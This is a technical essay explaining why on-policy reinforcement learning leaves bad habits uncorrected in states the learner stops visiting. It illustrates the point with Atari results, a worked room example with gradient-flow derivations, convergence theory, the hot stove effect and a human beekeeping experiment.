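# Unvisited states and the missing corrective gradient in on-policy reinforcement learning

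## How an on-policy learner produces its own training data

In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a score, and the training procedure makes well-scored behaviour more likely and badly scored behaviour less likely. In the on-policy form, the program trains only on situations that its own current behaviour has just brought about. If the program has a bad habit that appears only in one kind of situation, and it stops getting into that situation, training no longer penalises the habit, so the habit stays even if nothing in the program intends this.

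In the Atari game *Pitfall!*, the player runs through a jungle full of hazards and looks for treasure. According to *Go-Explore* (2019), which presents a method for games of this kind, treasures there bring 2,000 to 5,000 points but are rare, while penalties are common and can be as small as one point. Random play therefore mostly loses points. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a benchmark study of 60 Atari games, reports that many simple agents learn that staying put is best. One agent in the study used Sarsa(λ), an on-policy method that estimates how good each move is from the moves it actually makes. Its average score in *Pitfall!* was −0.3 after 10 million frames of play, −0.1 after 50 million, and 0.0 after both 100 million and 200 million. The last two averages had no spread across 24 trials. In *Tennis*, where random play also mostly loses points, the same agent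 averaged −0.1 at every measurement.

The extra hundred million frames didn't help because the agent stood still at the start and mostly collected more frames of the start. Its policy for handling the hazards further on may have been terrible, but its data contained almost nothing that could improve it. The agent made a random move one time in a hundred, which wasn't enough to carry it anywhere useful.

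Later agents have made progress in both games. *Never Give Up* (2020) reported the first agent to earn rewards in *Pitfall!* without human demonstrations, hand-made features or manipulation of the game's state, which it achieved by seeking out novelty. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) scored about 23 in *Tennis* within 200 million frames, while the 2017 agent scored −0.1 after the same amount of play. The earlier result therefore shows what happens when nothing pushes the learner away from where it already is, rather than a limit of reinforcement learning in general.

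### States, returns and advantages

The definitions below come from the general case in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019). A state *s* is the situation in which the learner acts, and an action *a* is one of the things it can do there. After each action, the environment returns a number, called the reward, and moves to a new state.

What the learner should care about is the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

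$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The Atari benchmark used 0.99, which still discounts distant rewards heavily. At that rate, a 4,000-point treasure 1,000 moves ahead is worth about 0.17 points now, less than avoiding an immediate one-point penalty.

A policy, written π(*a*|*s*), is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It can be a table with separate entries for every state, or a neural network in which all states share the same parameters. Once someone fixes the policy and the starting point, they have also fixed how often each state comes up. That is the visitation distribution:

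$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t = s)$$

The weight of a state *s* is the sum of the probabilities that the learner is in *s* at each time step, with later steps discounted and the total scaled so that the weights of all states add up to one. For the agent in *Pitfall!*, nearly all of the weight is on the opening screen.

The last definition is the advantage. Let *Q*(*s*,*a*) be the average return after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on, and let *V*(*s*) be the average return from *s* when the policy picks the action too. The advantage is the difference, *A*(*s*,*a*) = *Q*(*s*,*a*) − *V*(*s*). Suppose jumping gives an average return of 6, waiting gives 2, and the policy does each half the time. Then *V* is 4, jumping has an advantage of +2 and waiting has −2. If the policy shifts to jumping nine times in ten and the two returns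 don't change, *V* rises to 5.6. Jumping now has an advantage of only +0.4, and waiting has −3.6. Advantages are always relative to the current policy, and their average under that policy is zero.

### Whose data?

Most machine learning that people have heard of is supervised. Someone collects photographs and labels them, and a network trains to reproduce the labels. If the network mistakes a cat for a fox, the photograph stays in the collection, and the same mistake receives the same penalty on the next pass.

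In reinforcement learning, the learner's current policy can affect the data it trains on next. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) point out that if the best-looking action is to move left, samples from the left-hand side will dominate the training data, and if the best-looking action switches to the right, the data switch too. They warned that such feedback loops could leave the parameters stuck in a poor local minimum or make them diverge. *Off-Policy RL* (2025), an online explainer, names two differences from supervised learning: the reward function cannot be differentiated, and the policy itself, rather than a separate process, generates the samples.

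In each round of on-policy training, the current policy acts for a while, and the program records every state, action and reward. It then estimates an advantage for each recorded action, typically by comparing the return that followed with a prediction of the policy's average return from that state. Next it adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions with positive advantages become more likely in the states where they occurred, and actions with negative advantages less likely. Then it throws the data away and starts again with the changed policy.

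The adjustment follows the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters θ raises the expected return *J* fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;A^{\pi}(s,a)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The rightmost factor, ∇log π, is the change to the parameters that makes action *a* more likely in state *s*. The advantage sets the sign and size of that change. A negative advantage produces a corrective gradient, an update that makes the action less likely in that state because it turned out badly there. The factor π(*a*|*s*) weights each action by how often the policy takes it, and *d*(*s*) weights each state by how often the policy visits it, so a state with weight zero adds nothing to the sum. The fraction in front only undoes the scaling in the definition of *d*.

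In the earlier state, where jumping and waiting are equally likely, the policy can be a table in which each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its entry. The program samples a jump, which has advantage +2. With a step size of 0.1, the update raises the entry for jumping by 0.1 and lowers the entry for waiting by 0.1, so the probability of jumping rises from 50% to about 55%. If the program had sampled waiting, with advantage −2, the update would have been the same.

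Using the formula doesn't require computing *d* or π. Running the policy already produces states and actions in the right proportions, so an average over the recorded steps estimates the whole double sum. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) proved that this works in general. They also pointed out that the formula contains no derivative of *d*, even though changing the policy changes which states the learner visits. The formula is still exact because the *Q* of an action already includes the benefit or harm of ending up in the states it leads to. In on-policy training, the learner has to estimate that benefit or harm from its own visits.

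### On-policy and off-policy

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) quotes Sutton and Barto's textbook, which defines on-policy methods as those that evaluate or improve "the policy that is used to make decisions". Off-policy methods learn about one policy from data that another policy generated.

REINFORCE, the oldest and simplest policy gradient method, is on-policy. It runs the policy, puts the actual returns into the policy gradient formula, and updates the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the version that became a standard. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In their algorithm, several copies of the current policy act in parallel for a fixed number of steps, and the program then makes several passes over the resulting batch of data before collecting a new one.

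PPO makes several passes over each batch before discarding it. This is a problem for the theory, because after the first update the data no longer come from quite the policy being trained. PPO handles this by limiting how far each sample can push the policy. It tracks the ratio between an action's new probability and its probability when the batch was collected. Once that ratio has moved by 20% in the direction the advantage favours, the sample no longer pushes it further. For an action that had a probability of 10%, the push stops at 12% if the action went well and at 8% if it went badly. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it.

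Q-learning with a replay buffer is the usual example of an off-policy method. It learns *Q* directly. For each recorded step, it moves its estimate of *Q*(*s*,*a*) toward the reward received plus the discounted value of the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. This target doesn't depend on what the learner did next, so the step can come from any policy. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames of play in the buffer and trained on random batches of 32, which mixed the behaviour of many past versions of the learner. The learner acted entirely at random at first, and one time in ten after a million frames.

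This does not solve the problem in *Pitfall!*. The other main agent in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* was a Q-learner of this type, also with a million frames of memory, and after 200 million frames it scored −21.4 in *Pitfall!* and −23.9 in *Tennis*. Both scores are worse than those the on-policy agent got by doing almost nothing. The study does not isolate the reason, and games like these may be hard in more than one way. But a memory filled only by earlier versions of the same learner contains only states that those versions visited. Off-policy learning allows data from other sources, but whoever sets up the training decides whether to include any.

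### Language models

The same scheme applies to language models almost unchanged. The action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and each new token is added to it to form the next state. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on mathematics, writes PPO in this form, with the probability of each token depending on the question and the tokens before it. The reward usually comes once, at the end, for instance for a correct final answer.

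*DeepSeekMath* also allows a comparison of supervised and reinforcement learning, because its model went through both. In the supervised stage, the model trained on 776,000 problems with ready-made solutions. It had to predict every token of each solution, including tokens it would never have written itself. In the reinforcement learning stage, the developers supplied about 144,000 questions and the model wrote the solutions, so it reached every state partway through a solution by way of tokens it had written.

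This makes the data very uneven. If a model opens its solution with a certain approach once in 10,000 attempts, then 64 attempts at a question have about a 0.6% chance of including that approach. When none of them includes it, the data also lacks everything that could have followed from it.

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the second network that PPO needs, often as large as the first, to predict the average return from each state. Instead, the current policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt (64 per question in *DeepSeekMath*), a reward model or a checker scores each one, and the group's mean score serves as the baseline. An answer's advantage is its score minus this mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of four is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation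 about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem, and only comparison across many answers can distinguish the two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than competing methods, for the related reason that an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

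In *DeepSeekMath*, the policy got a single update after each round of sampling, which keeps the method very close to the textbook on-policy case. Larger systems depart from it slightly. *Off-Policy RL* explains that the copy of the model that writes the answers may lag a few updates behind the copy in training, or run at lower numerical precision, and that developers reweight the samples to correct for the gap. The data still come from a near-identical model. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, calls on-policy sampling in groups the dominant recipe for training language models to reason, and builds on the limitation that every advantage is zero when every answer in a group fails, which follows from the arithmetic.

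## Why a penalty never incurred corrects nothing

The policy gradient adds up contributions from every state and every action. In a neural network these contributions all act on the same parameters, so training in one state can alter behaviour in another. A table has no such channel, which makes it the plainest place to see what happens in a state that the learner doesn't visit. Suppose the table has one entry θ(*s*,*a*) for each state and action, with the same exponential rule as in the jumping example, which is called softmax. The derivative of the expected return with respect to a single entry is then

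$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta(s,a)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d^{\pi}(s)\;\pi(a\mid s)\;A^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Agarwal and colleagues state this formula, which follows from the general one in a few lines. Changing θ(*s*,*a*) changes the policy only in *s*, so the sum over states reduces to one term. Raising θ(*s*,*a*) changes log π(*b*|*s*) at the rate 1 − π(*a*|*s*) if *b* = *a* and −π(*a*|*s*) otherwise. Weighting these rates by π and *A* and summing over actions gives π(*a*|*s*)*A*(*s*,*a*) minus π(*a*|*s*) times the average advantage. The average advantage is zero, which leaves π(*a*|*s*)*A*(*s*,*a*).

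The derivative is a product, so it is zero whenever one of its factors is zero. If the policy never visits *s*, then *d*(*s*) is zero and every entry for that state keeps its value, whether the policy would behave well or disastrously there. If the policy visits *s* but never takes *a*, then π(*a*|*s*) is zero and the entry for *a* doesn't change. If *a* does exactly as well as the policy's average in *s*, the advantage is zero. That can mean there is nothing to correct, but it also happens when the policy takes the same terrible action every time, because the average is then that action's own return.

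A softmax probability never reaches zero, but it can get close enough to stall learning even in a state that the learner visits constantly. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with one state and three actions, which have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, exact gradient steps come close to the best policy within 100 iterations. If the learner starts from 1%, 5% and 94%, it first shifts towards the action with reward 0.9 and needs more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

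Common changes to the algorithm still weight each state's update by how often the policy visits that state. Implementations of PPO usually draw steps uniformly from the collected data, without discounting the later ones as the theory requires. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, show that this replaces the discounted visitation distribution with an undiscounted one, and that the update is still visits times action probability times advantage. Developers also often add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for acting unpredictably. In Mei and colleagues' formula for that case, the bonus changes the advantage, but *d*(*s*) still multiplies the whole expression, so the bonus doesn't encourage unpredictable actions in states the policy never visits.

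### The room example

Consider a learner that stands at a door. With probability *p* it enters a room, and otherwise it walks away and the episode ends with reward 0. In the room it does something bad with probability *q*, for a reward of −1, or something good, for a reward of +1. There is no discounting. The expected return is

$$J = p\,(1-2q)$$

The best policy always enters and always does the good act, for a return of 1. Let *u* and *v* be the logits of *p* and *q*, that is, *u* = ln(*p*/(1−*p*)) and *v* = ln(*q*/(1−*q*)). These are the numbers that training adjusts, and their derivatives are

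$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial u} = p(1-p)(1-2q), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial v} = -2\,p\,q(1-q)$$

Both derivatives agree with the table formula. Without discounting, *d*(*s*)/(1−γ) becomes the expected number of visits per episode, which is 1 for the door and *p* for the room. The bad act has probability *q* and an advantage of −1 − (1−2*q*) = −2(1−*q*), and multiplying this advantage by *p* and *q* gives the derivative for *v*.

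Suppose the learner has a strong bad habit but no preference about entering the room, with *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.99. The derivative is −0.245 for the door and −0.0099 for the bad act, so training pushes the learner away from the room about 25 times as hard as from the bad act. Both changes raise the return, but not entering is the quicker way to avoid the penalty, and each reduction in the chance of entering also reduces how much training happens in the room.

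The correction is weak because the return is compared with the learner's average, which the habit has already lowered. At *q* = 0.99 the average return in the room is −0.98, so a return of −1 is only 0.02 worse than usual. The good act, at +1, is 1.98 better than usual, but the learner does it on only one visit in a hundred. These rare visits still account for 99% of the expected update, and the penalty accounts for the other 1%.

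A harsher penalty makes the imbalance worse. If the penalty for the bad act is 10 instead of 1, both derivatives grow, but the one for the door grows faster, and the ratio rises from 25 to about 45. Making the room no worse than the alternative removes the push away from the door. If the reward for the bad act is 0, the same as for walking away, the room has a slightly positive expected return, and training makes entering a little more likely while it reduces the bad act.

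Suppose training has brought *p* down to 0.001 while *q* is still about 0.99. The derivative for the bad act is then about −0.00002. That figure assumes an exact average over infinitely many episodes, but a real training run samples a finite number. A batch of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of including no visits to the room, in which case its corrective gradient is exactly zero. Nearly all of the correction comes from visits where the learner does the good act, which happen about once in 100,000 episodes.

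This looks like successful training because the return starts at −0.49, rises with every expected update, and levels off just below 0. The agent in *Pitfall!* that stood still had a similar learning curve. A developer who doesn't know that the maximum return is 1 may be unable to tell from the average whether the agent has lost the bad habit or has only stopped visiting the states where the habit shows.

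### Which one falls first

Does the habit survive in the end? The two derivatives at a single moment don't settle it, since both change as training goes on. But the room is simple enough to solve exactly if the steps are very small. In that limit, called gradient flow, *u* and *v* change continuously at the rates given by their derivatives. A change in *v* changes *q* by *q*(1−*q*) times as much, so

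$$\frac{du}{dt} = p(1-p)(1-2q), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = -2\,p\,q^2(1-q)^2$$

Dividing one by the other removes time, and it also removes the factor *p* that the two have in common:

$$\frac{du}{dq} = -\frac{(1-p)(1-2q)}{2\,q^2(1-q)^2}$$

Since 1/(1−*p*) = 1 + *e*^*u*, everything that involves the door can go on the left and everything that involves the room on the right:

$$(1+e^u)\,du = -\frac{1-2q}{2\,q^2(1-q)^2}\,dq$$

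The left side integrates to *u* + *e*^*u*. The right side is the differential of 1/(2*q*(1−*q*)). It follows that the quantity

$$u + e^u - \frac{1}{2q(1-q)}$$

stays constant throughout training, and its starting value fixes the whole path. In particular it gives the lowest value that *p* ever reaches. That happens at *q* = 0.5, where the room has an expected return of 0 and entering is no longer worse than walking away.

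If *p* starts at 0.5 and *q* at 0.99, then *u* starts at 0 and the constant is 1 − 50.5 = −49.5. When *q* reaches 0.5, the last term is −2, so *u* + *e*^*u* must be −47.5, which puts *p* at about 2 × 10⁻²¹. If *q* starts at 0.9 instead, the constant is about −4.6, and *p* falls only to about 0.07.

| Initial chance of the bad act (*q*) | Lowest chance of entering (*p*), starting from 0.5 | Episodes per visit at that point |
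|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.34 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.07 | 15 |
| 0.95 | 0.0005 | 1,900 |
| 0.97 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 million |
| 0.99 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 4 × 10²⁰ |

The habits in the top two rows get corrected. At first *p* falls, but the learner still enters the room often enough to improve there. Once *q* drops below 0.5, entering yields more reward on average than staying out, so *p* rises again. Starting from 0.9, *q* falls to 0.5 after about 48 units of time, where one unit is roughly one update with a step size of 1. After about 96 units, *p* has returned to 0.5 and *q* has fallen to 0.1.

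From *q* = 0.99 the same recovery takes about 10²¹ units of time. While *q* stays high, the odds against entering the room grow by roughly one per unit of time, so *p* shrinks like 1/*t* and the total training in the room grows like log *t*. The room gets about as much training between updates 1,000 and 1,000,000 as between updates 1 and 1,000. Because this total has no upper limit, gradient flow does eventually correct the habit, but no training run is long enough to reach that point. In practice the habit is permanent, and the change from habits that correct themselves to habits that don't occurs between *q* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.97.

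The outcome also depends on how likely the learner is to enter the room at the start. With *q* held at 0.99, a learner that starts at *p* = 0.97 still ends up avoiding the room, with *p* falling to about 3 × 10⁻⁶. When *p* starts at 0.98, it falls only to 0.76, and when it starts at 0.99, it falls only to 0.98 before rising again. A learner that is nearly certain to enter changes that tendency slowly, for the same reason that it changes the bad act slowly, so it keeps entering and being corrected. Entrenched behaviours therefore lock in and mild ones get corrected, provided that the learner can stop reaching the situation more easily than it can stop misbehaving in it.

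### How much a small gradient can hide

In the room with *p* = 0.001, the gradient is close to zero and the return is a full point below the best possible. Agarwal and colleagues work out how large this gap can be in general. Training may start from one distribution over states, μ, while the developer cares about the return from another, ρ. Let π* be an optimal policy. The distribution mismatch coefficient is the largest value, over all states, of the ratio

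$$\frac{d^{\pi^*}_{\rho}(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

where the numerator is the visitation distribution of the optimal policy when it starts from ρ. The coefficient is large if good behaviour spends much of its time in a state where training rarely starts. Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, spells out when it is finite: training must have some chance of starting in every state that the optimal policy visits. If training starts in all states equally often, the coefficient is at most the number of states.

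The coefficient enters through what Agarwal and colleagues call gradient domination. Their lemma covers tables whose entries are the probabilities themselves, without the softmax rule, and it has this form:

$$V^*(\rho)-V^{\pi}(\rho)\;\le\;\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^*}_{\rho}(s)}{d^{\pi}_{\mu}(s)}\;\times\;\max_{\bar\pi}\,(\bar\pi-\pi)^{\top}\nabla_{\pi}V^{\pi}(\mu)$$

The left side is the shortfall, the difference between the best possible return and the current one. The last factor is the largest improvement that the gradient predicts for any switch to another policy π̄. When the first factor is moderate, a policy that the gradient can't improve must be close to optimal, so training can't get stuck at a bad policy.

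The proof starts from the fact that the shortfall equals the sum of the current policy's advantages along the optimal policy's path, with states weighted by *d*^π\*. Replacing the optimal policy's action in each state with the one that has the largest advantage cannot make this sum smaller. The gradient contains the same advantages but weights them by the current policy's visits, *d*^π. Multiplying and dividing by *d*^π in each state, then factoring out the largest ratio of *d*^π\* to *d*^π, bounds the first sum by a multiple of the second and gives the inequality.

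For the room at *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.99, the largest predicted improvement is *p*(4*q* − 1), or about 0.003. The optimal policy is in the room in every episode and the current policy in one out of 1,000, so the ratio is 1,000. The lemma then allows a shortfall of up to 2.96, and the true shortfall is about 1. The gradient can be close to zero even when the current policy is far from optimal, because that policy rarely visits the important state.

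The ratio in the lemma depends on the current policy, which changes during training. To get a guarantee for a whole run, Agarwal and colleagues use the fact that a policy's weight on a state is at least (1−γ) times the probability of starting there. This lets them replace the ratio with the mismatch coefficient divided by 1−γ. The number of iterations their theorem requires grows with the square of the coefficient, so putting a tenth as much starting probability on the important states raises that number a hundredfold. Xiao later proved a bound that depends less severely on the target accuracy and the discount factor. If training always starts at the door, μ is zero in the room, so the coefficient is infinite and neither theorem gives a guarantee.

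The softmax rule makes the problem somewhat worse because it also multiplies each derivative by π(*a*|*s*). Agarwal and colleagues point out that a softmax gradient can shrink to zero while the gradient with respect to the underlying probabilities does not.

### A chain of rooms

Agarwal and colleagues use a chain of *H* + 2 states to show that the missing guarantee is not just a weakness of the proof. The learner starts at one end, the only reward is at the other, and at each state one of four actions leads towards the reward. The discount factor is *H*/(*H*+1), so the reward keeps much of its value when discounted back to the start. They consider any policy that, in every state, gives all four actions some probability but the useful action less than one quarter. Uniformly random choice gives the useful action exactly one quarter, just outside this condition, so the policies covered are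 not unusual.

Such a policy has a positive chance of reaching every state, but its gradient has a size of at most (1/3)^(*H*/4), and its return falls short of the best by about (*H*+1)/8. With *H* = 1,000, the gradient is below 10⁻¹¹⁹ and the return is at least 125 points below the best, which is itself at most 1,001. Higher derivatives are also tiny, up to an order that grows roughly like *H*/log *H*. These measure curvature, which some optimisation methods use when the gradient alone gives no direction, but in the chain there is almost no curvature to use.

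If a learner leaves its usual path with a small probability ε at each step, it reaches a state *h* such steps away with probability ε^*h*, because the probabilities multiply. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, use this to argue that small random deviations cannot keep distant states in the training data unless the deviations fade extremely slowly. The room is the case *h* = 1. If it were behind five doors, each of which the learner passes one time in ten, the learner would reach it on average once in 100,000 episodes, even before training had taught it to avoid anything.

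### A limit of gradient-following

In the chain result, the learner makes no progress even with exact gradients, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the failure. Agarwal and colleagues note that algorithms that explore deliberately solve the same chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length. Their result applies to methods that search for a policy with a small gradient, because the poor starting policy already meets that criterion.

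Laroche and Tachet des Combes isolated the effect of visits in an experiment that also used a chain, where the learner can stop at any state for a small immediate reward or carry on towards a larger one at the end. They gave the algorithm the exact value of every action under its current policy, so it had nothing to discover, and varied only which states received updates. With on-policy updates, the algorithm failed on a chain of 15 states even when stopping at once was worth only a tenth as much as going to the end. Adding an entropy bonus didn't help. When they spread half of the update weight evenly over all states, the algorithm quickly found the best policy on a chain of 25 states, even though stopping was worth 95% as much as going on. The on-policy update used exact values too, but it multiplied them by a visit rate close to zero.

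The natural policy gradient rescales each update according to how strongly it changes the policy's behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues show that for a softmax table this rescaling cancels *d*(*s*) exactly, so each entry moves in proportion to its advantage alone. They prove that the method comes within ε of the best return after at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) iterations, with no mismatch coefficient in the bound. In the room, the logit of the bad act falls at a constant rate however rarely the learner enters. If *p* starts at 0.5 and *q* at 0.99, the bad act reaches even odds while *p* is still about 0.17. Under the ordinary gradient, *p* has fallen to 2 × 10⁻²¹ by that point.

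This works only because the calculation assumes exact advantages in the room. A learner that estimates advantages from its own episodes has to enter the room to get an estimate, and if it never does, there is nothing to rescale. The learner therefore has no evidence about an unvisited state, and even if someone supplied that evidence, the ordinary on-policy update would give it almost no weight.

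In some environments, no learner can keep collecting data from every state. *Achieving $\epsilon^{-2}$ Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026) includes a short proof of this for learning from one unbroken run of experience. If no policy can keep travelling between all the states, then no algorithm can visit each of them infinitely often, because that would require routes between all the states, which a policy could then follow. For example, a learner that has gone through a one-way door can't collect more data from the side it left, whatever its training rule.

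### Does training have to start everywhere?

Agarwal and colleagues proved that exact gradient ascent on a softmax table eventually reaches the best policy if training has a positive chance of starting in every state. They left open whether this holds when training never starts in some states. They worried about the factor *d*(*s*), which in effect scales down the learning rate in a state as visits to it become rare.

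Taken literally, the answer to the question is no. Mei and colleagues describe a problem in which every action returns the learner to the state it was already in. If training never starts in a given state, the learner never visits it, so the gradient there is always zero and the policy there never changes. This counterexample is valid but slightly disappointing, because the policy is bad only in a state it could never have reached from where training starts, so the mistake doesn't reduce the return from there. They left open the case of unichain problems, in which every policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. The room is a unichain problem if each episode ends with a return to the door.

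Laroche and Tachet des Combes add up the weight that each state receives over all of training, including step sizes, and show that updates with exact values are guaranteed to reach the best policy if this total is infinite for every state. They also prove that the guarantee fails without this condition, and conclude that starting distributions that omit some states do not suffice in general. Their proof that the guarantee fails uses a problem with one state and two actions. It fixes a finite total weight in advance, then chooses two rewards so close together that the updates are too small in total for the policy to settle on the better action. But an on-policy learner's weights depend on its own policy, and the proof doesn't show that a softmax learner would ever give only finite total weight to a state it can reach.

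In the room example, visits shrink like 1/*t*, but their sum is infinite, so the habit goes away after 10²¹ units of time. The result can be different if the table's entries are the probabilities themselves, because a probability can then reach exactly zero. Let *p* be the probability of entering the room and *q* the probability of the habit once inside. In gradient flow, *p*² + *q*(1−*q*) stays constant for as long as the learner still enters the room sometimes. From *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.99, *p* falls to about 0.10 and recovers. From *p* = 0.4 and the same *q*, *p* reaches zero when *q* is still 0.78. The room then gets no further updates, and because entering would still be worse than walking away, the learner stays outside forever. With tables of probabilities, a habit can therefore go uncorrected even when every state is reachable from the start and one more decision to enter would produce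 a correction.

For softmax tables in which every state is reachable, the question still appears to be open. Wang and colleagues prove convergence for the undiscounted updates that PPO-style training uses, but they assume a positive starting probability for every state that matters. *Beyond Stationarity* (2023), which studies problems with a fixed number of steps, explains that this assumption is hard to drop because the chance of visiting a later state depends on the policy's own parameters, and the starting distribution does not guarantee a minimum for that chance. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025) offers a partial replacement. If some optimal policy keeps returning to every state, then any policy that gives each action a positive probability also visits every state. The room with a return to the door satisfies this condition, but the result guarantees only a positive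 visit rate, which can be as small as the 2 × 10⁻²¹ found there.

A proof of eventual convergence would also guarantee little about real training runs. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs problems in which exact softmax gradient ascent takes exponentially long, even though the convergence theorem applies. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, attributes the delay to phases in which the policy gives the best action a probability close to zero. Starting in every state keeps the factor for visits from being an obstacle, but the factor for the action's own probability remains. A learner that starts in the room every time with *q* extremely close to 1 will still take a very long time to learn a different action.

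## Why undervalued options stay undervalued

The calculations for the room used exact values, so the learner was never mistaken about how an average visit would go. Real learners estimate values from experience, and avoidance can preserve mistakes in those estimates too. Someone who overrates a restaurant will go back and discover the mistake, while someone who underrates it will eat elsewhere and keep underrating it.

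Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between a safe option that always gives a reward of 0 and a risky option that gives +2 or −1 with equal probability. The risky option's expected reward is 0.5, but the learner can only find this out by trying it. The learner starts with the risky option, tracks its average reward, and sticks with it until that average falls below 0. It then switches to the safe option and never switches back, because choosing the safe option gives it no new information about the risky one.

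Half of all such learners quit after one try. Let *x* be the probability of ever quitting. A learner that wins the first round is 2 points up and has to lose 3 points overall before it quits. It loses each of those points with probability *x*, so

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}x^3$$

The relevant solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62, so about 62% of learners permanently give up the better option. Averaged over all learners, the final estimate of the risky option is about −0.33, even though every learner recorded every payoff correctly.

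If the payoffs are reversed, the risky option pays −2 or +1 and is worth −0.5 on average. Some learners get lucky early and overrate it, so they keep choosing it until their average eventually drops below 0. All of them end up with the safe option, which is now the right choice.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. They argued that people and organisations can seem to dislike risk and change without actually disliking them, because any process that repeats what has worked will be biased against risky and novel options.

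Denrell and March also found that the bias shrinks when adaptation is slower, less precise or less reliably remembered. In the example, if the learner has to try the risky option four times before judging it, the share of learners that give up the better option falls from 62% to about 42%. But they point out that such learners also persist longer with options that really are bad. When the risky option is the worse one, the original learner loses 1.6 points on average before it quits, and the learner that has to try four times loses 2.9.

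### Fewer samples instead of none

A softmax policy never stops sampling any option completely, so a model in which the learner permanently abandons an option is too simple to describe it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias remains even if the learner only samples a disliked option less often.

In Denrell's example, payoffs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner draws two payoffs, then draws ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected average of all its draws is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average. This happens because ten more draws shrink a first average of +1 to about +0.17 on average, while one more draw shrinks a first average of −1 only to about −0.67.

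The general result is short. Let *m* be the true mean, let *x*₁ be the average of the first *k* payoffs, and let *n* be the number of further payoffs, which depends on *x*₁. The first sample has weight *w* = *k*/(*k*+*n*) in the final average *x*₂. Since the later payoffs are right on average, the expected error comes entirely from the first sample:

$$E[x_2] - m = E[w\,(x_1 - m)] = \mathrm{Cov}(x_1, w)$$

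If a better start leads to more sampling, *w* falls as *x*₁ rises, so the covariance is negative. This holds for any payoff distribution with a finite mean and variance. The size of the bias depends on the noise. In the example, a standard deviation of 5 would make the bias five times as large.

Most learners still end up with beliefs that are too low even when they take proper account of sample size and trust two or three draws less than twelve. Denrell shows this with Bayesian learners, who start from a correct prior and update it by the rules of probability. With the same sampling rule, a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and payoff noise of variance 5, 57.7% finish with a belief below 0. Their beliefs are still right on average because the pessimists, who outnumber the optimists, have seen fewer draws and so hold less extreme beliefs.

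The bias fades as the learner collects more samples of an option. If the learner visits that option only once in a million episodes, the bias will take a very long time to fade.

### Bees that sting

People fall into the same trap. Denrell describes the experimental support for the effect as good, but Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, say the simplest version, with a single risky option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. They designed a task in which luck played no part.

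In one experiment, 101 participants played beekeepers. Each hive held one of 16 kinds of cartoon bee, which differed in their legs, wings, body pattern and antennae. Bees with a particular combination of two features, such as spots and antennae, were dangerous, and all the others were friendly. On each of 64 trials, a player could harvest honey or avoid the hive. Harvesting earned 2 cents if the bees were friendly and lost 10 cents if they were dangerous, while avoiding the hive earned nothing. One group saw an outcome only when they harvested. The other group also learned, whenever they avoided a hive, what they would have earned or lost by harvesting.

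In a final test without feedback, players who had seen every outcome chose correctly 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for those who had seen only the outcomes of their own harvests. When Rich and Gureckis asked which features mattered, 40.4% of the first group and 22.9% of the second named the right pair, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

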